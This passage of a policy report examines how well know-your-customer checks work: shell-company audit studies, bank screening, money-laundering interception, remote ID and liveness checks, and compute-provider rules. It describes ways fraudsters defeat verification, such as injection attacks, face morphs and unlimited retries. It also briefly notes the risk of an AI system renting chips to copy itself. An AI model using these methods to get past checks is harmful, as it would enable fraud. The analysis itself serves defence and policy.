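Offshore centres followed the rules much better than their reputation suggests. A customer needed more than 25 approaches to get an untraceable company there, against about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, many of which had written the rules. American providers ignored most of the emails. Of the 660 replies they did send, 324 were refusals, and in 274 of the other 336 they offered a company without asking for any identification, which is more than 40% of all replies. Per email sent, the American rate was about 9%, close to the world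 average, so a launderer could still have bought a company there by sending enough emails.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share that led to an offer with no questions asked rose from 8.7% to 10%, the share that led to full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and the share that were refused rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two pools of providers differed, and Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but a decade of new rules had clearly not brought a large improvement. Many of those rules created public registers of owners that nobody verified, such as the British one, which listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

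These figures measure offers, and some providers that promised a company with no questions asked may have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Some of the majority that never replied may have found the request suspicious. But refusal rates barely differed between risky and harmless-looking customers, so most refusals were probably not screening.

To test what might make providers behave better, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) also randomly varied whether the emails mentioned the international standards, the possibility of legal penalties, or what a reputable businessman ought to do. Their peer-reviewed analysis, *Anonymous shell companies*, covers 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms. The reminders had little effect overall, but firms in tax havens, which had faced years of outside pressure to tighten up, did respond to them.

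A country's official grade on the FATF standard for identifying companies' owners explained less than 4% of the variation in how its providers behaved. Findley and colleagues found that a broader index of financial law explained about 17%. The laws seem to matter a little, but much less than the grades would suggest.

### Whether banks look harder at risky customers

Anyone who buys an anonymous company still has to open a bank account for it, and under know-your-customer rules, banks should apply more scrutiny where the risk is greater. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies carried signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous.

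The banks answered, offered services and asked for owners' identities at rates that differed little or not at all between high-risk and low-risk customers. They were also insensitive to the amount of money on offer, which a bank weighing risk against profit would have considered. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that staff follow the same script whoever writes in. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, had reached a similar view by 2019. He said of the preventive measures expected of banks that "There's a 100% failure rate", meaning that banks complete forms without thinking about risk, not that every launderer gets through.

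### Interception rates

The best-known criticism of the anti-money-laundering system is that it catches almost no criminal money. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, while compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion. Other estimates cited by the New Zealand site interest.co.nz are higher but still small, at 0.2% worldwide (United Nations, 2011) and 1.1% for Europe (the police agency Europol, 2016).

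Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so all of these figures rest on a guess. Long-standing estimates put it at 2% to 5% of world output, according to *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), a review of Oliver Bullough's book on laundering in the International Monetary Fund's F&D Magazine. If world output is $100 trillion, that would be $2 trillion to $5 trillion, and Pol's $3 billion would be 0.06% to 0.15% of it.

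A bigger problem is that the $3 billion leaves out any crime that KYC prevents. It counts only money that the authorities seize, which depends on police, prosecutors and courts as well as banks. It doesn't reflect launderers whom banks turn away, or frauds abandoned because there was nowhere to put the proceeds. If KYC deterred crime perfectly, there would be very little to intercept. Comparing $300 billion in costs with $3 billion in recoveries is damning only if the main purpose of KYC is to recover money.

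### False alerts and the cost of compliance

Most of the alerts that banks investigate do not lead to a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts (4%). This fits the industry's commonly quoted false alert rate of 90% to 95%, but the two measures differ slightly. Several alerts can lead to one report, which makes the share of useful alerts higher than 4%, and an analyst may also close a genuine case by mistake.

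Banks that kept track said that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports they filed with FinCEN. This figure understates how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion on this work and employed about 14,000 people. That is $3,750 per suspicious activity report, but the money also paid for identity checks, sanctions screening and more than five million reports of large cash transactions. The banks had an interest in showing that the rules were expensive. Worldwide, the cost is "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars", according to a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter summarised in *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025).

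### What the rules do achieve

The system's defenders have much better evidence that it leaves useful records for investigators than that it acts as a deterrent or makes laundering harder. Nazzari and Reuter find that reports from banks, casinos and others frequently help American investigators of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or corroborating what they already have. Their review found no evidence that laundering is declining or getting harder or more expensive. If the rules made it much harder, launderers would presumably charge more.

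A deterrent effect would be hard to detect, though. Estimates of criminal money range from 2% to 5% of world output, so a fall of a quarter could easily go unnoticed. Judge and Kashyap consider the system an obvious improvement on having no rules, but think it falls far short of what is possible. That seems right, and it is a modest claim, since few people on either side of the argument propose removing the checks and letting anyone bank under any name.

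Nazzari and Reuter blame the poor performance partly on banks' incentives. Launderers can be profitable customers, so a bank that polices them works against its own interest. Regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank for violations, and many of the cases involved the board of directors rather than careless junior staff. Studies find that the fines have little effect on banks' share prices, or even raise them.

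### What carries over to AI companies and employers

The shell-company results suggest that a determined customer will look for the weakest intermediary. The FATF's assessments also suggest that checks are weaker outside banking. They rated 46% of countries non-compliant on customer checks by banks, and 70% on the same checks by lawyers, estate agents, company providers and similar businesses. A launderer needs only one careless provider, so the average standard matters less than the worst one that other institutions still accept. Companies that sell AI access through resellers, or hire through staffing agencies, have the same problem. American banking rules let a bank rely on another institution's identity checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and it certifies its programme to the bank every year. A model provider could require the same certification in a reseller's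 contract, but usually no regulator would supervise the reseller.

Banking experience also suggests that monitoring an account is worth more than verifying its owner once, though nobody has compared the two directly. The benefit with the best evidence is help for investigators, which comes from reports, and many of those result from monitoring. Financial firms often found unlicensed money transmitters because the volume of payments, the comments attached to them and the number of people involved didn't fit the customer's stated business. Many of these people used their own names and would have passed an identity check. AI providers can watch for similar mismatches, such as a "student" account that runs day and night, but they should expect many false alerts and will need people to review them.

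Other parts of the system will not transfer easily. Examiners can demand to see a bank's files, and regulators can fine it. This supervision has not made banks reliable, but they do seem to comply better than money services businesses, which are supervised more lightly, so companies with no such supervision may do worse. However, a bank earns money from a launderer who behaves quietly, whereas an AI company loses something when a competitor uses disguised accounts to copy its model, so it has its own reasons to catch the competitor. That incentive is missing when a customer pays for ordinary access and uses it to defraud somebody else. Proposals to extend KYC to cloud companies would create a legal duty in such cases.

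AI companies and employers also mostly lack a channel like the one banks use to report suspicious customers to FinCEN. A bank that files a report has legal protection if its suspicion turns out to be wrong, and investigators can combine its report with those from other banks. An AI company can close an account and may choose to warn its competitors, but it usually isn't required to tell any agency. The customer can then apply to another provider that doesn't know about the closure.

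## How remote document and face checks work, and how they fail

Banks, some AI companies and some employers verify people remotely by asking for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. Software compares the two pictures, runs several other tests, and then accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to staff. Applicants usually take the pictures alone on their own phones, so a fraudster controls the camera, the lighting and the internet connection.

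A fraudster with a synthetic identity can put their own face on a forged driving licence, so the document checks have to catch the fraud. A thief with a stolen passport has to get past the face match and the liveness check instead. None of these steps stops a rented identity, because its real owner can take the selfie.

### The document

The NIST guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require live capture, which confirms that a physical document is present and that the picture is not a doctored digital copy. Image generators can produce a picture of a licence in any name, but live capture forces a forger to print that picture or display it on a second screen. The software checks for signs of this, such as glare or the grid pattern of a display.

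The software then identifies the type of document and compares its layout, typeface and visible security features, such as holograms, with known examples. A phone camera misses some security features that an official holding the card can check by feeling for raised lettering or using ultraviolet light.

Next, the software reads the printed details and compares them with the barcode or with the lines of code at the foot of a passport's photo page. This catches a forger who changes the printed birth date and forgets the code, but a careful forger changes both, so a match proves little. Asking the issuer is better. American companies can check a driving licence against state records through a service run by the states' motor vehicle association. This exposes an invented licence, but not a copy of a real person's licence with a new photograph, unless the issuer compares the photograph too.

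A chip is much harder to forge. Most modern passports contain one that holds the owner's details and portrait along with a digital signature from the issuing country, and many phones can read it by radio. Changing one letter of the name invalidates the signature, and only the country's secret key can make a new one, so an image generator can't forge the data. Someone could copy the signed data onto another chip, so many passports also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip and lets a reader detect copies. NIST reserves its highest grade of evidence for documents with signed data. Ordinary American driving licences have no such chip, though some states now issue signed digital ones. A stolen passport still has a valid chip, so the company also needs to check the person's face.

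Criminals have been using AI to fake documents without this protection. In an alert on 13 November, FinCEN (2024) told banks that reports of suspected deepfakes, meaning realistic fake media made with AI, had increased since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated the images on driving licences and passports, and had sometimes combined an AI-made face with stolen details to create a synthetic identity. Some had opened accounts and used them to launder money from cheque fraud, loan fraud and online scams. FinCEN gave no totals, but it asked banks to include a standard phrase in future reports, which should make such cases easier to count.

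Banks often found the fakes when they checked a customer's documents a second time. A reverse image search might show that the portrait came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Banks found other cases because several accounts behaved alike, or because a customer logged in from an internet address that didn't fit their profile. Like the bank reports from 2021, this evidence covers only the cases that someone noticed.

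The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public tests of these products, and it does not name the vendors. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* covers the first round, in which 12 systems judged 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS published no detailed results for documents, but it advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%. NIST similarly limits systems to accepting at most 10% of fakes and refusing at most 10% of genuine documents.

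DHS held a second round of tests between July 2025 and January 2026, using more than 2,000 documents, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a notice from Microblink, one of the vendors. Only one of the seven document systems met the department's minimum standards for both kinds of error (Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*). That system, Microblink's, accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents. A system from Incode refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a forged card was more likely to pass than a real one. The vendor of that system has not identified itself, so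 buyers don't know which product to avoid.

### The face match

The software finds the portrait in the picture of the document, turns the portrait and the selfie into lists of numbers that describe each face, and scores how similar they are. The false match rate, which NIST limits to 1 in 10,000, is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate, which NIST limits to 1 in 100, is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

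Matching a selfie to the portrait on an identity document is the step commercial software does best. In the first DHS round, 16 systems compared selfies from 1,633 paid volunteers with document portraits, making more than 1,000 genuine comparisons and more than 500,000 impostor ones. Nine of the 16 met both of NIST's limits. The worst system failed to match anyone to their own document. Fifty-five percent of all errors happened before any comparison, when the software failed to extract a usable face from the picture of the document.

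The second round again used 16 systems, with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Ten systems met the minimum standards, and five met a stricter set. Three rejected more than half of the genuine people. Paravision's system had the fewest false matches, 26 in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons (Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*).

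These false match rates are for impostors picked at random, so they understate the risk from an impostor who resembles the victim. When the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 kept them to an acceptable level (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). That would turn a rate of 1 in 10,000 into roughly 1 in 900. A thief with thousands of stolen documents can improve his chances by using the one whose owner looks most like him.

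A fraudster can also get a misleading photograph into a genuine document. A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces and resembles both. If one of them submits it with a passport application, both may be able to use the passport, and every check on the document, including its chip, will succeed. Ngan and Grother (2025), researchers at NIST, conclude that the threat is much smaller when the issuer can trust how the photograph was taken. Many countries, however, let applicants submit their own photographs.

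Face matching does not protect against a face swap, in which software replaces the fraudster's face with the victim's in a video. The face in the video matches the portrait, so the check must establish that the face belongs to the person holding the phone.

### The liveness check

A liveness check is meant to detect presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a printed photograph, plays a video on another screen or wears a mask. A passive check analyses an ordinary selfie, while an active check requires an action from the user, such as blinking or turning their head.

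ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for liveness checks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software classifies as real people. Testers calculate it separately for each type of attack, so that good results on printed photographs don't offset bad results on masks. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that the software classifies as attacks. NIST requires systems to let through fewer than 7% of attacks, and counts an attack as successful only if it also passes the face match. NIST sets no limit on how many real people a liveness check may reject.

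In the first DHS round, 660 volunteers tried six active and 15 passive systems, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system let through 2% of attacks that used printed photographs or screens, and the worst let through 88%. Real people had more trouble with active checks. The median active system passed 85% of them, and the error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system rejected no real users.

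The second round had 6 active and 12 passive systems. Only two of the active systems met the DHS minimum standard of refusing no more than 5% of real people. Identy's system stopped every attack but refused 6% of real people and took about 18 seconds per check.

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) found that lighting and phone model greatly affect presentation attack detection in their DHS-funded study, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They tested nine passive products on selfies from 634 volunteers and three phone models. The vendors had set each product to refuse about 1% of real people.

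| Conditions | Products that refused under 3% of real people on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level lighting, with an automated app and no help | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One product refused nobody in office lighting, but in near darkness it refused 66% of people using an iPhone and 4% of the same group on a Samsung. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical product that refuses 1.4% of real people under good conditions refuses 2.8% with the automated app and 5.4% in the dark. They did not measure attacks, but they expect security to get worse too. Nearly all users are genuine, so a company that gets many complaints will be tempted to loosen the settings, which would let more attacks succeed even in good light.

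In 2023, NIST tested 82 passive algorithms against nine types of attack. Realistic silicone masks were among the hardest to detect, and only three algorithms refused fewer than 5% of genuine users in the mask test (Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*). Combining several algorithms improved the results, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

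### Injection attacks and deepfakes

In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the connection between the phone and the vendor's server. One way is to install a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a real webcam. Another is to use an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer, or a phone with its built-in protections removed. Liveness software that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen will find neither, so it has to detect flaws in the forged face itself. The DHS liveness tests covered presentation attacks, such as masks and printouts, so a product that stopped them all may still be vulnerable to injection.

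Temoshok and colleagues consider all remote identity proofing vulnerable to injection attacks, including video calls with trained staff. Their guidelines require technical controls that raise confidence that the camera is genuine, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and tampered phones. They also recommend, but do not require, device attestation, in which the phone produces a signed statement that its hardware and software are unmodified. A fraudster can still point an untampered phone at a very good screen, but liveness software has some chance of catching such a presentation attack. Kantara, which certifies identity services, released criteria for the new guidelines in 2026 (Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*), so assessors can now check for controls against injection.

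FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks, though it accepts that criminals may have tools that generate answers in real time. It suggests that banks watch how customers respond to a request for a live check, because someone with a false document may claim repeated technical problems or ask to communicate another way. NIST requires staff on video calls to make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera, which some face-swapping software handles badly. Employers can try the same thing in remote interviews.

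NIST also requires vendors to search the submitted pictures and video for traces of forgery, but it sets no limit on how many forgeries they may miss. A vendor has to test its detection software on whatever fakes are available and tell clients the miss rate if they ask. These results may be too optimistic, because detectors tend to do worse on fakes made with tools they weren't trained on. With morphs, which are well studied, a detector examining a single photograph can be very accurate if it was trained on the software that made the morph, but its accuracy drops sharply with unfamiliar software (CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*). Ngan and Grother judge that some morph detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice, but this may not hold for video, because morphs are photographs and fraudsters change their video tools often.

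Human reviewers probably can't be relied on to catch fakes that automated checks miss. In 2024, FinCEN considered AI-made content difficult to tell from the real thing in many cases. NIST tells staff to watch for delays, sound that is out of step with the lips, and uneven skin tone. These are faults in particular tools, and better tools will presumably have fewer of them. NIST requires annual tests of how well staff compare faces, but sets no pass mark for spotting deepfakes.

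### The device, the network and repeat applicants

Vendors also examine the applicant's phone and internet connection. NIST recommends checking how long the applicant's phone number or email account has existed, whether the number has recently moved to a new device, whether the postal address is a virtual mailbox, and whether the internet address and the pace of applications look normal. A vendor can combine these signals into a risk score and send high-risk cases to its staff.

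Fraudsters can disguise their location and buy older accounts. The signals are little help against a careful fraudster who wants one account and has an ordinary phone. They become more useful as the fraud grows, because someone who wants a thousand accounts must find a thousand phones, numbers and addresses or start reusing them. AI has made faces and documents cheap to fake, but it hasn't made phones cheaper.

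A vendor can also compare each new selfie with the photos of its existing customers. This is one of the few face checks that work against a fraudster who puts his own face on many forged licences. NIST allows at most one false hit per 1,000 searches and requires a person to review a hit before the company refuses anyone, since the two people may be twins. The search fails if the fraudster uses a different AI-made face each time, but then he also has to get past the liveness check.

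### Errors across the whole check

A genuine applicant has to pass every step, so the chances of refusal add up.

| Step | NIST limit on fakes accepted | NIST limit on genuine applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 10% | 10% |
| Face match | 0.01% | 1% |
| Liveness | under 7% | none |

A product that only just met the limits for document and face checks would reject about 11% of genuine people before the liveness check, if the errors were independent.

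Tests of complete products have found refusal rates in that range or higher. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the General Services Administration, a federal agency, and asked 3,991 people across the United States to try five commercial products on their own phones. The products wrongly refused 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers left out people who gave up partway through, who may have had more difficulty. They could also be lower, because participants weren't told whether they had passed and so didn't know to try again, as a real customer would. The researchers did not report how well the products caught fraud.

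Results can be worse when a company assembles its own system. DHS calculated how 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness products would perform. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory works on these tests, was promoting its testing services. Many of the combinations also contain at least one very poor product, which lowers the median. A careful buyer would avoid those products, but one who relies on vendors' own figures may not know which they are.

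Errors also fall unevenly on different groups. In the General Services Administration study, one product had an average refusal rate of 15.8%, but its rates for Black participants and for participants with the darkest skin were above 21.3%, the highest rate the researchers would have attributed to chance. Another product was unusually lenient towards Asian American and Pacific Islander participants.

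The researchers call a product "equitable" if every group falls within its range. For the best product, that range was 6% to 15%, so it could have refused one group twice as often as another and still qualified. NIST's guidelines for the biometric step are stricter and allow a group's error rate to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. A study of this size could easily miss such a gap.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks face-matching algorithms, attributes the two types of matching error to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality, and poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, so better cameras and instructions can help. False matches vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group than from another. This can happen if the training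 data contained too few people from the first group. A company can't fix these differences by improving its app, and NIST does not consider it feasible to set a different threshold for each group.

### Rare impostors, retries and cost

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for accounts and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are impostors. A check that catches 95% of impostors stops 4,750 and lets 250 through. If it also wrongly refuses 3% of genuine applicants, a much lower rate than any product achieved in the General Services Administration study, it refuses 29,850 of the 995,000 genuine people. Only about 14% of the 34,600 people refused are impostors.

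The check is still useful, since it cuts the share of impostors from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 3,900 account holders. But a company that treated every refusal as attempted fraud would be wrong about six times out of seven. If the check refused 15% of genuine people, which is typical of the products in that study, only about 3% of refusals would be fraud. Staff would need almost 2,900 hours to review the original 34,600 refusals at five minutes each.

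If attempts were independent, letting people who fail try a second time would cut the number of genuine people refused from 29,850 to about 900, but raise the number of impostors who got through from 250 to about 490. In practice, a second try would help fewer genuine people, because someone with an old phone or a worn licence will probably fail again for the same reason.

Unlimited retries make a remote check much easier to beat. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that criminals attacking an online check can work in private, cheaply and as often as they like. If an impostor has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of failing 20 independent attempts in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because the same bad forgery may fail every time, but a fraudster can also learn from each refusal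 and improve. Companies can limit attempts by device, document and face. They can also avoid telling applicants exactly what went wrong, though this makes it harder for honest people to correct a mistake.

A fraudster cares about the cost of each account that passes, which is the cost per attempt divided by the pass rate. If an attempt costs $5 and 5% succeed, he needs 20 attempts on average and pays $100 per account. Improving the check so that only 1% succeed raises this to $500. If AI instead cuts the cost of an attempt to 50 cents, the cost per account falls from $100 to $10, even though the check is as accurate as before. A vendor's catch rate therefore isn't enough to work out the cost per account, which also depends on the cost of an attempt, and the vendor can't measure that in a laboratory.

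Whether $100 is enough depends on what the account is worth. It might deter someone who wants a free trial, but not someone building a synthetic borrower, which Auriemma estimated costs a lender about $15,000 on average. Making forgeries more expensive also helps only until a successful one costs more than paying a real person to take the selfie. After that, a fraudster will do better to rent an identity.

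## Compute providers: identifying who rents large amounts of computing power

Training a large AI model usually takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent instead of buying. They open an account with a compute provider, often a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and use the chips over the internet. Since 2021, American officials and researchers have proposed that these providers identify their customers much as banks do. Most of these customers are companies, so finding out who owns the company is more useful than checking someone's face.

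### Why compute is a useful checkpoint

The computing power ("compute") used to train AI models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, while hardware prices fell much more slowly. Most developers could not afford their own data centres, so they rented from cloud companies, most of which were American. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that a government wanting to know who is building the most powerful models therefore has relatively few businesses to deal with.

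Compute is also easy to measure. Providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour) and can convert chip-hours to a number of calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 calculations a second. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, or at most 2.6 × 10^24 calculations. The real number is often less than half that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

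A provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a government that lets a chip leave the country can't get it back or control how its owner uses it. A buyer could also combine small lots of exported chips into a large cluster. Egan and Heim therefore think cloud access can be controlled more precisely than hardware.

The case for identity checks by compute providers has become weaker in one respect. The largest AI developers now have their own data centres or have them built for them, so a rule for compute providers misses some of the biggest users. Egan and Heim allowed for this by suggesting that the scheme might also cover companies that use their own chips.

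### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to create one, but only for customers whose compute use reached a high threshold, set as a total number of calculations. Most customers would never reach it. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry, since better training methods let developers do more with the same compute.

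Providers would gather information about each customer above the threshold, verify the customer's identity and look for signs of fraud. Egan and Heim take this model from banking, where the check on a company includes its owners. They also want providers to confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly so that an AI system acting on its own can't rent chips to run copies of itself.

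The provider would then keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government, and the government could order the provider to refuse access. The reports would go to the Department of Commerce, which would need to hire people who understood them. The United States would also encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers could not avoid the checks by renting abroad.

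The scheme covers the compute used to train models but not the compute used to run them. That was a sensible simplification in 2023, but running models now takes a large share of compute. A customer who wants to run thousands of AI agents may also be as worrying as one who wants to train a new model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and others, proposes a broader role for providers. They would secure the models and data on their machines, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers say about their activities, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending access. Verification goes well beyond a bank-style identity check. For example, a developer might tell a regulator how much compute it used to train a model, and the provider could confirm the figure.

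### The executive orders and the 2024 proposal

The first American attempt to require identity checks for cloud customers was a response to foreign hackers, who rented American servers to make their traffic look domestic and abandoned them before investigators arrived. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

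Under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer rented compute to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The order used a threshold of 10^26 calculations until the Commerce Department settled on a definition. Reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, or 32,000 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $140 million, so few customers would have come close.

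Commerce combined the two orders in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required every American provider of rented computing infrastructure to have a written customer identification programme, a term the department took from banking. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and identify the beneficial owners of companies. They would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and certify their programmes to Commerce every year. Providers with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption.

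The proposal had no minimum size for identification, so it would have covered a student abroad renting a small server for a few dollars a month as well as a foreign AI company spending millions. It had no minimum because the rule was originally aimed at hackers, who don't need much compute, but this made it far more burdensome than Egan and Heim's scheme.

Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but left the 2021 order in place. American policy has since relied on export controls instead.

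### Why export controls did not cover the cloud

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions did not cover renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could use the same chip in somebody else's data centre. BIS had said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

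A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. Guidance from BIS (2026) in May reminded exporters of this because some had thought the requirement had lapsed. A legal commentary on Mondaq advised them to look up a buyer's parent company and headquarters before shipping anything.

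Congress has tried to close this gap several times. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips by users in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that it would cost American cloud companies business while China built up its own supply or rented elsewhere.

The Remote Access Security Act is less absolute. It would give Commerce clear authority to control remote access to restricted technology as it controls physical exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among pending legislation.

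### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to the agency's press release (BIS, 2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, and the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before.

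BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips, not the cloud service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

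Wiley reads the rule as keeping part of BIS's old position on cloud computing but narrowing what that position allows. Some news summaries go further and say the rule treats remote access as an export.

#### How much compute is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200, a more recent Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Fewer newer chips are needed. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS agreed to consider licences for selling China chips with a TPP below 21,000, and it takes at least 572 of those to reach the threshold.

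TPP measures capacity, so a limit on it doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counts total use. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 calculations a second, or 5.8 × 10^24 over 90 days if the chips ran at full speed throughout. A customer just below the limit whose chips averaged 40% of full speed would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 calculations in the 2023 order. The new rule is therefore much stricter than the old one about how much compute a Chinese company can use at once, but it lets the company keep using a smaller amount indefinitely.

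BIS measures capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with several sites may have to add up their capacity, and the firm suggests that operators consider separating the compute they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

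#### What the companies must check and know

Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This goes further than the American bank rule, under which a bank may generally accept what a company tells it about its owners. Companies that take due diligence on indirect control seriously have to find out who owns or controls a customer's registered owners.

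American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. The government can infer that awareness when a company disregards facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning more. A data-centre operator that never asks who owns its largest customer is taking a legal risk. An operator that investigates properly but is deceived by a skilful lie is probably safe from liability, much like a bank whose reasonable belief about a customer's identity turns out to be wrong.

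If a data centre already has the chips and later starts providing compute above the threshold to a Chinese-owned company, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if they played no part in the original export. The licence requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

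#### Deadlines and exemptions

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that needs a new generation of chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable", so some affected companies may dispute them.

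Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports on the shipments go to the government.

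BIS describes the restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. By that description, they don't cover a Chinese-owned company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody exported the chips. The 2024 proposal would have covered this case.

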